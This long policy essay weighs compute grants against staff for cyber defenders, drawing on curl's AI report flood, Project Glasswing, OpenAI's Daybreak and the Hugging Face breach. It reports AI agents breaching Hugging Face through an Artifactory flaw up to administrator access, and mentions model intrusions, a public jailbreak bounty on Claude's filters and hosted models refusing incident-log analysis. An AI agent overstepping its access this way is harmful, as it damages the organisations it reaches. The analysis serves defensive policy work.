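Suppose a remedy pays people to find and fix 1,000 flaws. If each rate were the chance that an attacker would find a given flaw within a year, then without the remedy, attackers would have found the following numbers of these flaws in that year.

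| Estimate | Rate | Flaws out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | 5.7% | 57 |
| Ozment | just under 8% | just under 80 |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 10.8% | 108 |
| Herr and colleagues, all software | 12.7% | 127 |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% | 219 |

At Chrome's average bounty of $1,160, the 1,000 flaws would cost $1.16 million. For each flaw that attackers would otherwise have found, that is about $20,000 at the lowest rate in the table and about $5,300 at the highest.

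Only the RAND rate is annual, since the figures from Herr and colleagues have no fixed one-year window, and none of the rates measures attackers directly. The RAND figure leaves out flaws that another group found and kept secret. People mostly stop reporting a flaw once its maker has fixed it, so the figures from Herr and colleagues miss anyone who would have found it later. Both omissions make the figures lower than the true rate. But the people who report flaws are not the people who exploit them, and the two groups may look in different places.

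Rescorla's other concern, that some users install fixes late, can change the answer. Suppose attackers learn to exploit half of the 1,000 published flaws and 10% of users have not installed the fixes. The published flaws then do as much harm as 50 secret flaws that expose everyone (1,000 × 0.5 × 0.1). At the RAND rate, the search prevents 57 such secret flaws, so it hardly helps. At the Android rate, it is clearly worthwhile. If 20% of users are late, the harm doubles to the equivalent of 100 secret flaws, and the search does more harm than good at the RAND rate. These shares are illustrative, but they show why a remedy that pays for discovery needs to address installation too. The objection doesn't apply to a company that fixes its own servers, because it has no late users.

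Later evidence from browsers gives more support to searching for flaws. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) used how often flaws were rediscovered in Chromium (the open-source base of Chrome) and Firefox to measure how hard they are to find. They concluded that finding and fixing flaws makes it harder for attackers to find others. They also found that outside hunters, internal teams and attackers tended to find different types of flaws, and recommended steering hunters toward the types that attackers use. A remedy could do this by tying rewards to the weaknesses the incident exposed.

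### What happened when curl stopped paying

AI has since made reports much easier to produce. The best-documented case is curl, a free program and library for transferring data, installed perhaps 30 billion times in phones, cars, televisions and other products. Its bounty had worked well for years. According to The Stack, it led to about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for a little over $100,000, a price per flaw close to Chrome's.

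During 2025, people began sending curl large numbers of AI-written reports about flaws that did not exist. The project ended its bounty on 1 February 2026 and moved its reports from HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub. *curl security moves again* (2026) called the move a mistake, and the project returned to HackerOne in March without bringing back the rewards.

The invented reports then almost disappeared, but the total kept growing. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that by late May the project was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Curl was no longer paying for reports, so the increase fits Sridhar and Ng's finding that money is not the main reason people submit them, although the hunters' tools were also improving fast.

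It is hard to tell how much ending the bounty improved the quality of reports. It removed the reason to send junk, but maintainers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Better AI models probably explain much of the change.

Accurate reports have been harder to deal with than nonsense. For each one, Stenberg has to check the claim, judge how serious it is, write a patch, trace when the flaw entered the code and write a public advisory. The patch is usually quick. The whole process takes hours to days per issue, and better reports take longer, according to the slides for his October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026).

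In July the curl project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg wrote in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that nothing had needed an emergency response, though he could not yet know whether attackers had benefited. He had promised to keep supporting paying customers during the break, which gave worried companies a reason to sign up, but none did. The companies that depend on curl seem content to let someone else pay for its security, as one would expect from the argument about underfunded maintainers.

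The break did not reduce the flow of reports for long. About 10 arrived each day for several days in October, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 24 October. Two days later, the project began handling low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that more people could help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) admitted that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws, and described the maintainers as "brought to the brink".

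### A free search as a gift in kind

In November, curl received something very close to an in-kind remedy, though nobody owed it one. A maintainer had signed the project up for OSS-Scanner, a free service that Anthropic runs to scan important open-source projects using its own models and machines. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reported that 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs arrived in a single email.

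| The project's verdict on the 45 claims | Number |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Bug without security consequences | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The wrong claim came with a proposed patch that would have introduced the vulnerability it described. Still, 41 of the 45 claims identified a real problem, and Stenberg considered the reports high in quality, though they labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. The project had also recently raised its threshold for what counts as a vulnerability. Many reports included proposed patches, but people usually had to write the fix themselves. Eleven of the bugs still had no fix almost two weeks later.

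If each claim took four hours to assess, the gift took 180 hours of work by skilled volunteers and employees, or 36 hours for each minor vulnerability. Stenberg was glad to have the bugs, since fixing them improves curl, but wrote that the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial. In a settlement, a developer could have listed such a search at a high price even though the recipient did much of the work.

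### Whether AI searchers find the same flaws

AI could raise the rediscovery rate, because people who run the same model on the same code are likely to find the same flaws. Stenberg sees very detailed duplicates among curl's reports and attributes them to shared tools. He also thinks that if curl had not asked for Anthropic's search, others would probably have found and reported the same flaws. He adds that when the project publishes a fix, an "army of AI-using researchers" looks for similar mistakes in nearby code.

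But curl's history also shows that one search misses a lot. In May, Anthropic's Mythos model found a single vulnerability in curl. According to the security company AISLE (2026), the announcement prompted many others to search, and curl's next release fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities, six of which AISLE's own tool had found. AISLE has an interest in showing that its tool finds what Mythos missed, but the later reports from many other people support the point.

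Rescorla's two premises may therefore be changing in opposite directions. Flaws look even more plentiful than they did in 2004, so any search is less likely to exhaust them. But when attackers and defenders use the same tools, they are more likely to find the same flaws. Nobody seems to have published a rediscovery estimate for AI searches comparable to the older ones. If the rediscovery rate for flaws that a popular model can find were 50%, fixing 1,000 of them would remove 500 that attackers would otherwise have found.

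The flaws to fix first are then the ones that cheap, widely available models can find, and these also cost the least to look for. An expensive search with a restricted model may find more impressive flaws, but ones that no attacker would have found for years. Such a search makes more sense if attackers will soon have an equally good model.

### Google's pause and bounties for AI systems

Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty on 1 October 2026. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, quotes Google blaming a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, writes that Google had already warned in March about a surge in reports, including some of invented bugs.

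That is almost the opposite of Stenberg's account, in which invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring (*ignore the slop*, 2026). One possible reason is that Google was still paying for reports. If a report costs a few cents to generate and might earn a reward, sending hundreds of bad ones can be profitable. Google has closed this bounty for now, but its other bounties remain open. So does its Patch Rewards Program, which pays people for improving the security of its open-source projects rather than for reporting problems. Google plans to announce its next steps in early 2027.

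Some developers also offer bounties for flaws in AI systems themselves, such as prompts that bypass a model's safety rules. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to break a new set of filters on its Claude model. Anthropic says 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying, and that it paid four of them a total of $55,000, or about $15 for every hour worked by all participants. A prize can therefore attract a lot of work from people who mostly win nothing.

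These bounties don't rely on users to install fixes promptly, since the developer can change the filters on its own servers. But they would not have prevented the July breach, because outside hunters could not reach the internal test where it started. They also mainly improve the developer's own product, so a developer should not get credit for them as help to other defenders.

### Red-team time for one victim

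Bounty hunters see public software or the outside of a company's systems, and they bear the risk of finding nothing because they earn money only for success. A red team works inside the company, and whoever pays for its hours bears that risk.

A skilled tester can spend a week on a project and find few vulnerabilities. In early June, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI, presumably using its models. Stenberg wrote in his letter of 12 June that this produced 22 issues. The project treated one as a confirmed vulnerability, and the rest were bugs, unclear documentation and a few false alarms. Many people were already searching curl for vulnerabilities at the time, so this was close to the worst case for diminishing returns.

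Hugging Face's internal systems would be a better target. A red team could retrace the agents' route from the malicious dataset to administrator access, test whether an alert reaches someone in time, and check the repairs afterward. No open bounty can offer this, because few companies would let strangers explore their internal networks. The red team would also send its reports to a single security team, at a pace that team had agreed to.

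Hugging Face could keep its remaining weaknesses from OpenAI by choosing an independent company to do the testing. OpenAI would pay the company and give it the relevant agent traces. Most successful bounty hunters found only one flaw, so two teams testing for two weeks each would probably find more flaws than one team testing for four weeks.

Almost all the benefit of red-team time would go to Hugging Face, so it makes sense as part of a remedy for the victim but is an expensive way to help everyone else.

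### Choosing between discovery, triage and repair

A software team can fix only the flaws that someone has found, and only as many as it has time to handle. Suppose a project receives 60 valid reports a month and can fix 40, so its backlog grows by 20 a month. Paying for a search that doubles the reports to 120 would still leave it fixing 40, and the backlog would grow by 80 a month. Paying for another engineer who can handle 20 reports a month would raise the number of fixes to 60.

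In his October slides, Stenberg quotes an example of the imbalance from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Triage, which means sorting reports by whether they are real and how much they matter, would have cost $128,000 at half an hour per finding. At those proportions, a $1 million budget would put less than $2,500 toward the scan and the rest toward triage, leaving nothing for repairs. Deeper searches need far more compute per finding, and AI can do some of the triage. Even so, compute would have to become a much larger part of the cost before it was the project's main shortage.

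A remedy should therefore fund searches for vulnerabilities in software that has had little scrutiny and whose maintainers have time to respond. Small, widely used libraries may have had little scrutiny, but their maintainers often lack time, so a grant to search them should also pay for an engineer to handle the results. For projects like curl, which already receive more reports than they can handle, almost all the money should go to triage and repair.

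The terms can also keep donated findings from burdening maintainers. The developer could earn credit only for fixes that maintainers accept, rather than for every report its models produce. Maintainers could limit monthly submissions and require each one to include a short explanation written by a person, a way to reproduce the flaw and a tested patch. A developer credited this way would prefer easy fixes to important ones, so the credit should depend on how severe the maintainers judge each flaw to be.

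In May, Stenberg asked for money to pay more developers. One percent of the $100 million that Delangue requested would pay four developers $250,000 each for a year. In June, Stenberg thanked two new sponsors of curl, which were each giving $1,000 a month.

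## Whether extra compute helps defenders more than attackers

Giving defenders compute makes sense only if it reduces the harm from attacks. Let H be the expected harm, in dollars, from cyberattacks over the next year, given the tools and money attackers will have by then. Compute is worth buying if an extra dollar of it lowers H by more than a dollar. If an extra dollar of an engineer's time would lower H further, defenders should get the engineer instead. Extra compute could also raise H, because tools that detect vulnerabilities can help criminals find a way in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses this risk.

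### When both sides search for the same flaws

The offense-defense balance is how much attackers gain from the same resources compared with defenders. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how this balance changes as both sides invest more. It models cyberattacks as a race to find zero-days, which it defines as flaws that attackers have found and defenders have not.

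Suppose a piece of software contains N flaws. Attackers find A of them at random, and defenders independently find and fix D. A flaw that attackers have found is still open with probability (N − D) / N, so the number of zero-days attackers can expect, S, is

S = A × (N − D) / N

as long as neither side finds more than N. The table applies this to software with 10 flaws when both sides find the same number.

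| Flaws each side finds | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both search only a little for software flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so attackers can use almost everything they find. As both search harder, defenders fix most of the flaws and attackers have little left to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a wall along a border, where a complete wall is worth much more than twice as much as half a wall because an invader can walk around the half. Other things being equal, they expected better automated tools to favor attackers at first and defenders later.

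A compute grant differs from this race because it raises D without necessarily raising A, which always helps in the formula. Each extra flaw that defenders fix removes A / N of a zero-day on average, because A / N is the chance that attackers have found the same flaw. The grant therefore protects people more when attackers are searching hard. Rediscovery rates from bug bounty research are rough estimates of A / N.

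The result can change if the grant pays for a tool that anyone can download. Suppose attackers have found four of the 10 flaws and defenders three, which gives attackers 2.8 zero-days on average. If the tool lets each side find one more, that average rises to 3.0. If each side had instead found seven, the same tool would lower the average from 2.1 to 1.6. Roughly, a tool that helps both sides equally favors attackers while A + D is below N, and defenders after that.

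Most software still seems to be well below that point, since new AI models keep finding many flaws in code that people have searched for years. To pass it, defenders would have to find flaws faster than programmers add them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that AI coding assistants can introduce new ones. However, Garfinkel and Dafoe found that defenders do better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which may happen when they use similar AI tools.

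The formula also treats every flaw that defenders find as fixed. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) instead gives discovery and patching separate rates. In its main example, the attackers' side grows at a net rate of 0.15, while defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.25 and patch them at 0.20. Both defensive rates exceed the attackers' growth rate, so the expected total number of exploits is finite, at 34. Doubling both sides' capability raises the attackers' growth rate to 0.55, discovery to 0.50 and patching to 1.20. Patching still exceeds the attackers' growth rate, but discovery no longer does, so the expected total has no limit.

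These rates are illustrative, but they show that an equal improvement on both sides can leave defenders worse off. If only the defenders' capability had doubled, both their rates would have been far above 0.15. That supports giving defenders new capability before attackers have it.

Some evidence suggests that AI doesn't inevitably favor attackers. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests in which AI agents attacked and defended under the same constraints. When a defense counted only if it kept the service running, the difference between the agents' success at attacking and at defending was not statistically significant. That doesn't prove the two sides were equal, and a contest gives every team a working defender, which many real organizations lack.

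Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that depend on old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. These organizations have often escaped attack because skilled criminals were scarce and had better targets. They are losing that protection as AI makes each additional attack cheaper. Murphy and Stone cite UK government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication. Whether AI favors offense or defense in theory makes little difference to a business that hasn't taken basic measures like these.

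### From a finding to an installed fix

A search for flaws protects no one until somebody has found a flaw, confirmed that it is real, written a patch and installed it. Over time, the slowest of these steps determines how many flaws an organization closes. The table shows how many flaws two imaginary companies can handle per month at each step.

| Company | Find | Confirm | Write the patch | Install | Flaws closed |
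|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short of staff | 80 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Short of staff, with twice the searching | 160 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Short of staff, with twice the installing | 80 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Short of compute | 20 | 60 | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| Short of compute, with twice the searching | 40 | 60 | 40 | 50 | 40 |

Doubling the search doubles the protection of the company that is short of compute. The company that is short of staff gets no extra protection, and its backlog of unconfirmed reports grows by 100 a month instead of 20.

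This treats all flaws as equally dangerous. If one in 10 is serious, doubling the search lets the understaffed company find 16 serious flaws a month instead of eight. A team that could recognize them quickly could fix all 16 and leave minor ones for later, so finding more flaws can help even when the number of fixes stays the same.

But too many reports also make it harder to recognize the serious ones. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models this by assuming that a team ranks reports less well once they exceed its capacity to assess them. With the model's sensitivity parameter set to 1, a team that receives twice as many reports as it can assess ranks them half as well.

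Faghani also simulated 260 systems connected through a few central hubs, in which AI sped up the discovery of flaws eightfold. Doubling the capacity to fix flaws left a risk score of 0.66. Weakening the connections between systems by 60%, to make it harder for an intruder to spread, left a score of 0.83, and doing both left 0.62. These results conflict with the paper's abstract, which suggests that weakening connections can do more than faster fixing in such networks. The scores also depend on settings that few organizations could measure, so they are weak evidence of how much either step would help a real company.

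Flaws that defenders have found but not fixed create a separate risk. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) argues that a company's list of confirmed, unfixed flaws is worth more to an attacker than its source code, because the list saves the attacker the work of searching. The flaws on the list may also be worse than average, because teams tend to do the easy fixes first and leave the ones that require redesigning part of a system.

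AI can speed up some of the later steps. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI found 77% of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%, or nearly four of every five it found, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. If AI did as well on real software, writing patches would rarely be the slowest step.

However, a patch written for a contest doesn't have to be shipped to customers. Sistany argues that most of the expense of patching comes from checking that a fix breaks nothing else, adapting it to older versions, scheduling its release and getting customers to upgrade. Sistany knows of no published breakdown of these costs, so the argument is plausible but untested.

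Figures suggest that installing fixes is slow. Sistany cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which covers flaws that attackers were already known to be using. Organizations fully fixed 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Meanwhile, the number of such flaws that the security company Qualys saw on its customers' systems grew by 78%. Teams worked through each flaw they reached about as fast as before, but they reached a smaller share. These changes predate the most capable hacking models of 2026.

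Equifax did not need to discover new flaws to prevent its 2017 breach. Murphy and Stone recount that the maker of a software component had announced the flaw two months before intruders exploited it, and Equifax had started patching within days. But it missed one old application, and then took 76 days to notice the attack. An audit years earlier had recommended a complete inventory of the company's systems. An AI agent that searched the network for outdated software might have found the forgotten application, so compute can help defenders install patches as well as discover flaws.

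Compute can also help defenders notice an attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* points out that intruders usually have to take several actions, and that each one is a chance to detect them. A model that reads alerts overnight could be valuable against agents as fast as those that broke into Hugging Face. But the company would still need a person, or an automated system it trusts, to shut the intruder out.

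### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the closest thing so far to a test of Delangue's proposal. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and committed up to $100 million in usage credits, the same amount Delangue requested three months later, along with $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The project was voluntary and did not settle any claim.

The credits paid for Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws. About 50 organizations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access at first. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organizations.

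Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within about a month, the project's partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they or the model rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over 10 times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier Claude model.

Progress was much slower in free software, where Anthropic searched for flaws and volunteers often had to fix them. By 22 May, Mythos had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 projects. Security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of those the model rated high or critical, and about 91% were real. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

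| Count | Reported to maintainers | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 22 May, serious flaws only | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, early June | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Garrity, early September | About 2,500 | 202 | 8% |

The June count comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The September count comes from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), which uses Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes at the time, or about 17% of the reported flaws, and Garrity could not reconcile the two counts. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data.

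Anthropic offered some innocent explanations in May. Maintainers were still early in the usual 90 days for preparing a fix, and some of them patch flaws without announcing it. The first explanation was much weaker by September, when the 90 days had passed for everything in the May count. By then, Anthropic had recorded 26,153 findings, most of which had not reached a maintainer because people had to check them first.

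The severity ratings also seem too high. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare Claude's ratings with the maintainers', Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Security expert Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches suspicious and criticized Anthropic for withholding details. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Government tests support Anthropic on a related ability, turning known flaws into working attacks. Mythos scored 57.2 on one such test, and OpenAI's best public model at the time scored 40.7.

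*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) is the best study of whether the program improved security. It compares 13 large firms that had access, including Anthropic itself, with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms exclude, from six months before the launch to six months after. Before the launch, the firms with access each disclosed about 29 vulnerabilities a month. Relative to the Chinese firms, their disclosures rose by about 120%, or 36 more per firm each month, and disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by about 150%.

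The choice of comparison matters because China has different disclosure rules and its firms are mostly much smaller. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40% and less certain. That comparison also stops in May, because some of those firms may have gained access in June.

Vendors took no longer than before to repair flaws that an outside program had reported to them, and Linux distributors still typically shipped fixes within a day. Neither measure counts flaws that the firms had found but not yet fixed, so a large unmeasured backlog could be building up. The 13 firms together disclosed about 470 extra vulnerabilities a month, far fewer than the 10,000 serious ones that all the partners found in the first month.

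The extra disclosures did not seem to help or hurt attackers. The number of the firms' disclosed vulnerabilities that attackers exploited did not measurably change. Mosk could rule out a doubling of attacks, but not a moderate rise or fall. The share that attackers exploited fell, by about two-thirds on some measures, because the firms were disclosing more flaws that nobody was using. Six months may be too short to see a benefit, because only about four zero-days a month came to light in the firms' products and attackers had probably prepared most of them before the launch.

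The program may also have helped firms outside it. Independent researchers, who had no access to Mythos, moved away from code that participating firms were now searching with the model. A researcher who had worked only on those firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. This effect depends on independent researchers having other code worth searching, and would shrink if every firm had the same model.

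Mosk therefore provides good evidence that a better model helps well-staffed firms find and fix more flaws. It is weaker evidence for Delangue's proposal, because these firms gained a model nobody else could use, whereas a grant of chip-hours would let people make more use of models they already have. Mosk also couldn't see whether customers installed the patches.

In response, Anthropic promised in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) to steadily shift its support from finding vulnerabilities to reporting them, fixing them and deploying the patched software. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) likewise concludes that model-assisted work should aim for fixes that maintainers accept, especially in open-source software.

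### Daybreak for Frontline Defenders

OpenAI's $1 billion September program, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, reaches the kind of organization that Project Glasswing mostly left out. Like Project Glasswing, it is voluntary and not a remedy.

Eligible recipients include water and wastewater systems, electric grid operators, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits and maintainers of open-source software. OpenAI first offered access in the United States, then on 23 September also offered it to Ukraine's government for defending civilian infrastructure.

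If recipients use the full amount in six months, as OpenAI hopes, they will get through the sum Delangue requested about every 18 days.

Take-up is hard to judge from OpenAI's launch figures. OpenAI reported that 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were using Daybreak, but these had joined before the new offer and included security companies and law enforcement agencies. Utilities from 40 states and the District of Columbia had attended a meeting that week. OpenAI was also starting a pilot with MS-ISAC, a center that shares threat information among thousands of US public bodies, but Help Net Security noted that OpenAI had not said how large the first group would be.

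The evidence of results presented at the launch came from OpenAI's earlier help for water systems. OpenAI did not say how many flaws the teams had fixed or compare their systems with others that had received no help. Counts of credits used and fixes installed would show whether the larger program is reaching its intended recipients.

The main doubt is whether those recipients have enough people. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* pointed out that a rural water authority with a better scanner still has the same two engineers. Axios reports that many utilities also need workers who know how to protect pumps, valves and other physical equipment. OpenAI has partly anticipated this by including training, hands-on help and more than 35 partner products and services. A small utility could benefit without hiring anyone if a partner's staff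 handle the alerts and install the fixes, but probably not if it receives only credits.

Others gained capability at the same time as defenders. On the day it announced the program, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it places in its own "Critical" category for cyber capability. OpenAI restricts how the public can use such models, so A and D did not necessarily rise equally. Even so, an evaluation of Daybreak should compare recipients with similar organizations over the same months, not with their own position before September.

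### The attacks of late 2026

The attacks that followed do not show a shortage of defensive compute. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to better ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

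A business that lacks two-factor authentication should therefore turn it on before paying for an advanced search of its code. The intrusions by Anthropic's models, which exploited similarly basic weaknesses, support the same priority. But good security practice takes labor that many of the victims don't have. The agency's finding also covers only the attacks it had seen. The Hugging Face breach involved a previously unknown flaw on OpenAI's side, and attackers may use more such flaws as cheap models improve.

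Installing patches faster is part of good practice, but it carries risks. In November, the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes…* (2026) that organizations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found, and that such patching can cause glitches. The US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to such patching. The government and the companies affected by a cluster of outages that month said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack.

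Outages count toward H as well. Suppose a company tests a patch for a week before installing it, and the delay carries a 1% chance of a break-in that would cost $2 million. The expected loss is $20,000. Installing the patch at once carries a 2% chance of an outage. If the outage would cost $200,000, the expected loss is $4,000, and the company should install the patch immediately. If it would cost $5 million, as it might at a hospital or an airport, the expected loss is $100,000, and the company should test first. Compute could help by speeding up those tests if the company has a copy of the system to run them on.

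### Which defenders are short of compute

The value of a compute grant depends mostly on who receives it.

| Defender | What is scarce | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Independent researchers and builders of defensive tools | Compute and access to the best models | Compute or model access |
| Large software makers | Access to the best models at first, then time to check and release fixes | Model access, followed by tools for testing fixes |
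| Maintainers of popular free software | Time to assess reports and write fixes | Paid maintainers |
| Small utilities, hospitals and local governments | Staff to install fixes and respond to alerts | Engineers or a managed security service |
| Operators of equipment that no longer gets patches | Patches | Replacement, or isolation from the internet |

Delangue's community includes many people in the first row, so his request made more sense than sending chip-hours to water utilities would have. They could use the compute to train open defensive models or test ways of catching hostile agents. Their work would protect a utility only after somebody turned it into a product the utility could run, which would take more time and money.

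Large software makers are poor candidates for a compute grant because they can usually buy their own compute, although their customers benefit when these companies fix more flaws. Project Glasswing helped the companies because it gave them a model they couldn't buy, and because they had engineers to deal with the results.

Free-software maintainers lack programmers who know their projects, and small utilities lack staff who can install an update without stopping the pumps. AI agents may eventually do much of this work, which would make compute more valuable to both groups.

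Old equipment is the clearest case in which compute can't solve the problem. If a controller's maker has gone out of business, a search may confirm that the controller is vulnerable, but its owner will have no patch to install. The owner can block outside connections to it or replace it. A remedy in kind could cover either, but an AI developer has no particular advantage in supplying industrial controllers, so cash would work just as well.

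### What would show an effect

To judge whether a grant has made anyone safer, evaluators should scan every organization themselves, with the same tools, and count how many known flaws are still open after 30 days. Sistany warns that an organization can improve the share of known flaws it fixes by looking for fewer flaws. That share is still more useful than the number of credits used or flaws found, neither of which would show that a grant had improved safety.

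A fund with more eligible applicants than it can support could use a lottery to assign them to three groups. The first would get compute, the second would get engineers' time of the same value, and the third would get nothing until the following year. Comparing the first and third groups would show whether compute helps, and comparing the first and second would show whether it helps more than staff.

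Break-ins are the outcome that matters most, but they may be too rare for such a trial. Suppose 5% of organizations suffer a serious break-in each year and the help reduces this to 4%. The trial would need about 6,700 organizations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Permitted attacks would give an answer with far fewer organizations. Skilled testers could spend the same number of hours trying to break into each one, without knowing what help, if any, it had received. If they got into 60% of the unaided organizations and 40% of those with extra compute, fewer than 100 in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The testers should use the AI tools that criminals have at the time, and repeat the test six months later to see whether the benefit lasts as those tools improve.

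For grants to free software, the trial should randomize projects instead of organizations and measure how many running copies of the software have the fixes. It should also record how many hours maintainers spent handling the results.

A trial of this kind could still overstate the benefit to society if the help shifts attacks to other organizations. Evaluators could check for this by offering help to most of the eligible organizations in some industries and only a few in others. If break-ins at unaided organizations rose in the industries where most of their peers had received help, part of the apparent benefit would have come from shifting harm to them.

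## Own hardware, open models or supervised access

Even people who want OpenAI to compensate in kind disagree about how. Delangue asked for compute that his community could use to run any model. OpenAI instead gave Hugging Face hosted access to its restricted models and some of its staff's time. The difference between hosted access and compute had already mattered during the breach, when Hugging Face tried hosted models and had to give up on them for much of the work.

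### The refusals during the investigation

Hugging Face had to work out from its attack log what the intruder had done. Most of the actions had failed and some were decoys, so the staff needed to pick out the few that had done real damage. They had AI agents read the whole log, build a timeline and list the credentials the intruder had touched.

Hugging Face first used Anthropic's Opus and Fable models to analyze the attack log, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The models "refused a large part of that work" because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. With AI reading the log, the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

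Delangue told CBS News that the company had used a version of GLM 5.2 modified by Nvidia. The model ran on Hugging Face's own machines, so using it sent no data to China. A published model can still have flaws its users don't know about, and an attack is a bad time to look for them. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and check a model in advance. It also wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

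### Why filters block investigators

The filters failed because they could not distinguish launching an attack from responding to one, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). An investigator may paste in a malicious script and ask what it does, and an attacker who wants to improve the script might ask the same thing. The two cases differ in who owns the target and whether the owner has agreed to the work, but the script shows neither. Filters also can't rely on a user's stated purpose, because attackers can lie.

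Suppose 1,000 people submit attack code to a model. Refusing to help a defender does one unit of harm, and helping an attacker does much more. The table compares answering everyone with refusing everyone.

| Who is asking | Attackers per 1,000 | Harm from helping one attacker | Harm from answering all | Harm from refusing all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 950 |
| People with verified identities | 5 | 100 | 500 | 995 |
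| People with verified identities, asking for more dangerous help | 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 995 |

The developer should refuse strangers, answer verified users, and check people more strictly before giving the most dangerous help. The numbers are invented, but they show why a filter that fails a victim can still be a sensible rule for unknown users, and why developers have set up several levels of vetted access.

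Sending the log to a hosted model would have been risky even if the model had answered every question. The log referred to credentials that the intruder had stolen, so copies of them would have ended up on another company's servers, possibly while some still worked. Hugging Face also did not yet know whose model was attacking it, so it might have shown its evidence to the company responsible.

This concern matters less once a victim has replaced its credentials, because the old ones no longer work. A victim could also remove credentials from a log before sending it, but could easily miss one among thousands of events.

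### The case for open models

Delangue concluded that defenders need models they can run themselves. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched in late July, makes the same case. The Next Web counted 37 members at the time. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* now lists more than 100, including Amazon, Microsoft and JFrog, which makes the Artifactory software that OpenAI's agents exploited. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list.

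The alliance argues that defenders who have a copy of a model can inspect it, adapt it, keep sensitive data on their own systems, and keep working if a supplier has an outage or changes its rules. Its members are also contributing tools. Microsoft is offering a system that directs several AI agents to find exploitable bugs, and HPE is contributing a way to verify the identity of software (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The alliance also wants companies and governments to pay for shared datasets, attack simulators and testing tools, which Delangue's $100 million could help fund.

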